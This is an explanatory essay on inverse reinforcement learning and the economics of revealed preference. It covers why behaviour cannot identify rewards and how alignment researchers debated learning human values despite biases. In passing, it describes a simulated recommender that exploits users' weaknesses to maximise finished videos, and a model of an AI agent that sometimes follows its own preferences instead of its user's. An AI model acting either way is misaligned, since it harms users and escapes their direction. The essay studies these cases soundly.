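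The salads could instead have been mistakes. Rawat and Rust attribute this view to Bayesian IRL, a 2007 method that starts with a range of possible reward functions and updates their probabilities from observed behavior. On this view, the customer gets 2.20 on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth, an average of 1.98. Dropping the salad raises the average to 2.20, so the same orders and inferred rewards now support the opposite decision.

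Some IRL models include a third possibility, that the agent values randomness in its own behavior. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about this, though they note that the same mathematical term can represent the effort it takes to learn about the options.

Economists who use Rust's approach generally rely on hidden tastes to explain choices, which lets them treat the inferred rewards as a measure of welfare. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists estimated what Danish households want from cars and simulated different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. If some of the households' car purchases were mistakes, economists would need to calculate the welfare effects differently.

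Neither interpretation describes the lunch customer well. Every salad in the record comes from an advance order, so an observer who left timing out of the model would mistake a regular pattern for noise.

### Why rational behavior does not identify the reward

Even an agent who never makes a mistake and has no hidden tastes does not reveal a unique reward function. Take any reward function r, give each state s an arbitrary number h(s), and define a new reward:

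r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and E[h(s′)] is the average value of h(s′) given the current state and action. AI researchers call this change reward shaping. In a fixed environment, it never affects which policy is best.

For example, suppose an agent can stay or move in each of two states, A and B. The discount factor is 0.9. The original reward is 1 each for moving from A to B and for staying at B, and 0 otherwise. Let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = −2.

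| Action | Original reward r | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | 1 | −0.8 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 1.2 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 2 |

Under r, the best plan is to move to B and stay there, which earns 1 at every step. Under r′, moving from A to B earns −0.8 and staying at B earns 1.2 at every later step, for a discounted total of 10. Staying at A forever earns 0. An agent at B could earn 2 by moving to A, but moving and then returning to B for good is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, while staying is worth 12. The best plan under either reward is therefore to move from A to B and stay there.

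Shaping adds an amount to the reward for arriving in a state and subtracts it at the next step. Over time everything cancels except the number for the starting state, so every plan that starts at B gains 2 and every plan that starts at A gains nothing. Plans that start in the same state therefore keep the same order.

Now suppose the environment changes, and a coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does. The agent can no longer influence the future, so it should take the larger immediate reward. Under r, it still chooses "move" at A and "stay" at B. Under r′, it chooses "stay" at A, where 0 beats −0.8, and "move" at B, where 2 beats 1.2. An observer using r′ would now mispredict every choice, despite having predicted them all correctly before the change.

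Inferring rewards from an agent's behavior over time is harder than inferring preferences from shopping baskets. Unlimited data on a shopper's choices would at least reveal the shopper's ranking, but unlimited observation of an agent in one environment does not even show whether it gets more immediate reward from moving or from staying.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for a softmax agent with a known noise level, the rewards that fit a given policy are exactly those that shaping can produce. The example has four rewards, but the policy supplies only two independent numbers, the probabilities of moving from A and from B, so two remain free. Economists had a similar result by 2002. An agent who always takes the best action reveals even less, because the observer learns which action is best but not by how much.

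Van der Laan and colleagues explain that the logarithm of the policy itself is a reward function that always fits. For the record with 90 burgers, it assigns ln 0.9 to the burger and ln 0.1 to the salad. This is close to the empty formula Samuelson complained of, since it only relabels what the person does as a reward. But van der Laan and colleagues show that it correctly measures how much better one policy is than another for the agent, as long as the environment stays the same and the softmax model is true.

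### What can narrow the answer

One remedy is to know the reward for one action in each state. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction in which the researchers assume that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero. In the two-state example, an observer who knows that staying at A and moving from B both have a reward of 0 can reject r′, which assigns 2 to moving from B.

Kang describes such an assumption as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong value fits the behavior perfectly but may fail when circumstances change. Both descriptions are accurate, but the warning matters more to an observer who wants to learn someone's values. The observer has to get the known value from somewhere other than the observed choices.

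Another remedy is to watch the agent in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The coin toss creates such a difference. It makes the next state independent of the action, so a softmax agent's choices directly reveal the differences in immediate reward, and the observer can tell r from r′.

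This requires the reward to stay the same across environments, much as Samuelson had to assume that a shopper's tastes stayed the same from week to week. Rolland and colleagues also show that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather might. People may enjoy sunshine, but they cannot bring it about, so their choices do not show how much they enjoy it. Kőszegi and Rabin's result about happiness and menus rests on the same reasoning.

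Researchers can also restrict the form of the reward. In a 2018 experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to imitate an expert failed completely when two of its legs stopped working. Another method, which tried to separate the reward from the shaping terms, let the robot learn a new way to crawl. But this method is guaranteed to find the true reward, up to a constant, only if the reward depends on the state alone and each action in a given state always has the same result.

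### Learning from 110 million trips

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, which Google researchers describe in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn, with about 200 million states in total. Rawat and Rust report that the model has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips. It learns how travelers trade off expected travel time against features such as distance, road type and surface.

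The researchers reported routes that were 16 to 24 percent better, measured by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveler took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43 percent with a hand-designed formula to about 50 percent, a relative gain of 16 percent. The 24 percent gain was for two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

This is good evidence that IRL can predict what people will do, including on trips outside its training data. One learned reward function applies to every destination, so it can suggest routes between places that no recorded traveler has gone between. Rawat and Rust also cite two cases in which economists fitted a model of this general kind to people outside a field experiment's treatment group and accurately predicted how the treatment would change behavior.

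The road network, however, stays much the same from one trip to the next, so predicting routes is a weak test of whether the model has found the true reward. The researchers note that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and that their methods must add constraints to select one.

The measure also counts the traveler's own route as correct. The trips come from people who were using the app's navigation, and some of them probably took a turn because the app suggested it. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the suggestion is an ancillary condition, like a default. If a driver would have preferred a quieter road but had never heard of it, the trip still counts as evidence for the busy one.

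## How alignment writers argued over biased behavior

A driver who never hears of a quieter road loses little, but the stakes are higher if machines use behavior to learn what people value in general, as Stuart Russell proposes. Russell, who introduced IRL to machine learning with Andrew Ng, sets out three principles for building AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, and it should start out uncertain about what they are. The third principle, as Russell restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

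The uncertainty is a safety measure because a machine that may be wrong about people's preferences has a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. Russell counts everything people have ever done as behavior, including what they have written and filmed.

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell called the connection between preferences and behavior extremely complex. His example was Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed that Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, because he played losing moves. Russell added that people are short-sighted, weak-willed and emotional, and that they do not fully know their own preferences. For example, he said he did not know whether he would like durian, a fruit some people love and others find disgusting,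 because he had never tried it.

A machine that learns human values from behavior needs an account of how people make mistakes. Researchers had been arguing for several years about where that account could come from.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built particular biases into the model. Their simulated agents follow a softmax rule, but they may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, and the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so a month ahead, the agent prefers to wait the extra day.

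These agents walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. A "naive" agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise could explain the agents' routes.

In one test, an agent ends up at a donut shop on two walks and takes the longer route to a cafe on a third. A model that assumes no time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts, because it chose them more often. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59 percent probability that the agent prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 27 (54 percent) agreed, which is too close to an even split to show which way people lean.

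A clearer result came from 120 people who rated explanations of single walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it, even though they had already seen evidence that the agent liked the cafe.

Evans and colleagues used human judges because they assumed that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in familiar settings. They said later work should prioritize finding a standard other than human judgment. Their model treats the undiscounted utilities as what the agent really prefers. This interpretation would favor the salad for the lunch customer, but Bernheim argued that no data on choices could establish that it is correct.

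A known bias can even help the observer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns where that reward is.

### When more data does not help

In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called working out what this person wants the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

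Researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, but a model that perfectly predicted human behavior would predict people's mistakes too. A machine meant to make better decisions than people has to disregard those mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't help researchers identify them.

Christiano accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that there is any good answer to what a "perfect" version of a human would do.

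Steinhardt and Evans showed in 2017 that a wrong model of a person can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to this, because procrastination would also explain the delay.

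Checking a model's predictions may not expose the error. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work would be right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the real goal could be right every time, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first. Steinhardt and Evans concede that the details of how the person works might reveal the goal, but reply that models closer to the underlying mechanism do not always predict better, and that language models that ignored grammatical structure had outperformed those that included it.

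### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone is not enough to determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's competence and biases. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing.

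"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π when given R. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π whatever R is.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give three absurd pairs that fit any policy. For a lunch menu of salad and burger, they assign these rewards:

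| Planner | Salad, ordered the day before | Burger, ordered the day before | Salad, ordered at the counter | Burger, ordered at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and places the customer's usual orders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each pair predicts salad the day before and a burger at the counter. If every reward is zero, the customer does not care what they eat. If the customer always picks the highest reward, the cafeteria should fill every order as placed. If the customer always picks the lowest, the cafeteria should bring a burger when they order salad in advance and a salad when they ask for a burger at the counter.

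Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most reward any policy could get. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The lunch example shows why. Suppose salad is worth 1 to the customer and a burger −1, or the reverse. A machine that always serves salad has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in both cases. No policy can guarantee a lower average, because its regrets under a reward function and under the negative of that function add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, here 2. This worst case matters only if the observer cannot rule out the opposite reward function.

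### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is among the simplest explanations available.

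A sensible pair also has an opposite that is about equally simple. In one sensible pair, salad is worth 1, a burger ½ and the stale sandwich 0. The customer picks the best dish when ordering in advance, but at the counter takes a burger if there is one and the best dish otherwise. This fits all eight orders in the original lunch table. The opposite pair puts a minus sign in front of every reward and replaces "best" with "worst" in the description of the customer. The orders stay the same, but the stale sandwich, which the customer never chose, becomes the best lunch.

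Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the sandwich last because it assumes that choosing a dish counts in its favor. That assumption is reasonable, but it can't be inferred from the orders alone.

The results about simplicity are weaker than the one-line theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call them semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the true planner and reward function, and every other pair needs an extremely long program. To exclude such languages, they consider only "reasonable" ones, meaning those in which turning any fitting pair into an absurd or reversed one adds little length. This definition nearly assumes the conclusion, although they have good reason to think ordinary programming languages meet it.

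They also argue that a sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain facts such as how far an irrelevant number shifts a person's bids for wine or for chocolates. This is a conjecture they can't prove without defining "sensible", and they note that a precise definition would probably solve the whole problem. But the case against relying on simplicity holds without the conjecture, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program in any language that programmers use. A preference for simple explanations therefore cannot distinguish what the customer wants from its exact opposite.

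### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or which choices deserve respect, and that no observation of behavior can supply them. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples of such assumptions in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes.

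Economists make the same kind of assumptions when they decide which choices to count. Excluding the lunch customer's counter orders has much the same effect as adopting a planner that errs at the counter. But Bernheim and Rangel's analyst only has to say which orders to ignore, while an AI researcher who specifies a planner also has to say how the customer goes wrong and by how much. These extra assumptions let the researcher predict what the customer will do elsewhere. Kőszegi and Rabin's method is closer to the AI researchers' because it also models the mistakes.

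Russell responded to Armstrong's argument in the Future of Life Institute interview. He said it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves, and even expressed his misery at winning as joy. Russell thinks the word "preference" would then have no meaning. If someone resigns whenever they have an obvious win, it makes no sense to say that they want to win. He would assume "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, and so would infer that someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

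This is a sensible normative assumption, but it does not refute the theorem, and Russell described the disagreement as perhaps a matter of emphasis. It rules out the reversed Kasparov and the customer who secretly longs for the stale sandwich. It does not help with the salad and burger case, because neither order takes any calculation and the customer makes a different choice each time.

An observer could also try to examine a person's internal reasoning. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but the steps in her reasoning would reveal her aim. The observer would still have to know what each part of her thinking represents, which is similar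 to Bernheim's objection to using brain scans to settle such questions.

In everyday life, people often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share normative assumptions, which a machine might be able to learn from their judgments. But people agree least where agreement would be most useful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

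### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, so that nobody would have to guess the bias in advance. A wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person values. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If an observer blames impatience when the student had misjudged the time, the observer might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

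Researchers simulated agents on a grid with good and bad squares. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations or made detours around them, some misjudged the risk of slipping off course, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to predict an agent's moves from a map and a reward function, then worked backward through the network to find the rewards that best explained the agent's moves on other maps.

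Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behavior alone can't reveal both an agent's rewards and how it plans, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" had to make assumptions. The paper assumes that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. The same behavior could still come from an agent that has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them, so the paper also assumes either that the observer knows the true rewards on some maps or that the agent is close to optimal.

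Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network that approximates one. This was true even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Better networks would reduce the loss, but the assumptions would still be necessary. Shah and colleagues suspect that real people have different biases in different tasks, which an experiment on simulated agents could not test.

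A machine that could identify people's biases could also exploit them. In a simulation by Gorman and Armstrong, a program picks a daily video for each of 150 simulated users, who are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences or exploits their weaknesses, for instance with cliffhangers. When the program had information about both and aimed only for finished videos, users finished about 77 percent of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. When the program always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only 46 percent but scored about +3. The simulation assumes that satisfying a weakness is worth nothing to the user, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

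### Which economists the papers cite

The reference lists show that alignment writers borrowed some of these ideas from economics and developed others without citing economists who had made similar arguments.

| Work | Relevant work that it cites | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | David Laibson, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, on time inconsistency | Samuelson, Sen, Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim and Rangel |
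| Christiano | None | Samuelson, Sen, Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim and Rangel |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Samuelson on revealed preference; Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec on anchoring | Sen, Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim and Rangel |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* | Sen on social choice | Samuelson, Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim and Rangel |
| Gorman and Armstrong | Samuelson on revealed preference | Sen, Kőszegi and Rabin, Bernheim and Rangel |

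Evans and colleagues credit O'Donoghue and Rabin for the distinction between naive and sophisticated agents. They do not cite Rabin's later work with Kőszegi, which also infers preferences and false beliefs together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe revealed preference as an often acceptable approximation that people can take too far. They do not cite Bernheim, although their reversed planner closely resembles his warning about decision processes that pick the worst option. These writers may have known the work they did not cite, but nothing in their papers shows that they took the argument about mistakes from welfare economics.

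Russell draws on economics more generally. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of his book, he uses "preferences" in the economist's sense. In the interview, he said that economists offer people direct choices, such as one between two pizzas, and that this is a reasonable way to learn what they prefer.

### Recent proposals

The two literatures have since moved closer together. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues trace IRL's assumptions to revealed preference and cite Sen as well as Rubinstein and Salant. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no preference to infer. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

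They suggest inferring preferences by treating biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention. This "resource rationality" would narrow the range of possible planners, and they think it may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and were doubtful, partly because they thought the approach assumes that human goals roughly match evolution's.

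Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that an AI system should instead meet standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, that the people it affects have negotiated. The lunch customer's assistant would then need a rule about whether to mention yesterday's order, but not a theory of what the customer really wants. This approach still relies on normative assumptions, but people would have to argue about them openly instead of leaving them to whoever designs the model.

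Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) approach the problem as economists in *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, arguing that deferring to revealed preference does little about mistakes, while nudging people requires assumptions about what is good for everyone. They propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people work out what they would choose on their most considered judgment, given all the information available. This lets each person identify their own mistakes. However, it gives priority to reflective choices, and Bernheim and Rangel doubted that choices made away from temptation are always the better guide. A thought partner could also influence the judgment it is helping someone reach.

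Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies the economists' method to the machine. An AI agent chooses for a user, sometimes following the user's preferences and sometimes its own. The probability that it picks x from menu S is

ρ(x,S) = α · u(x)/Σu(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv(y)

where u is the user's utility, v is the AI's, α is the probability that the AI follows the user, and the sums run over everything on the menu. If the analyst can observe the user's choices as well, the model generally reveals all three. The evidence is that removing one option from a menu can change how often the AI picks a second option relative to a third, which would not happen if a single utility function governed its choices.

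If there are at least four options, an analyst who sees only the AI's choices can still recover both utility functions in all but exceptional cases, but cannot tell which one is the user's. An AI that follows its user 70 percent of the time makes exactly the same choices as one that has the two utility functions swapped and follows its user 30 percent of the time. The analyst can measure how far the AI's preferences differ from the user's, but needs a further assumption to tell them apart, such as that the AI follows the user more than half the time.
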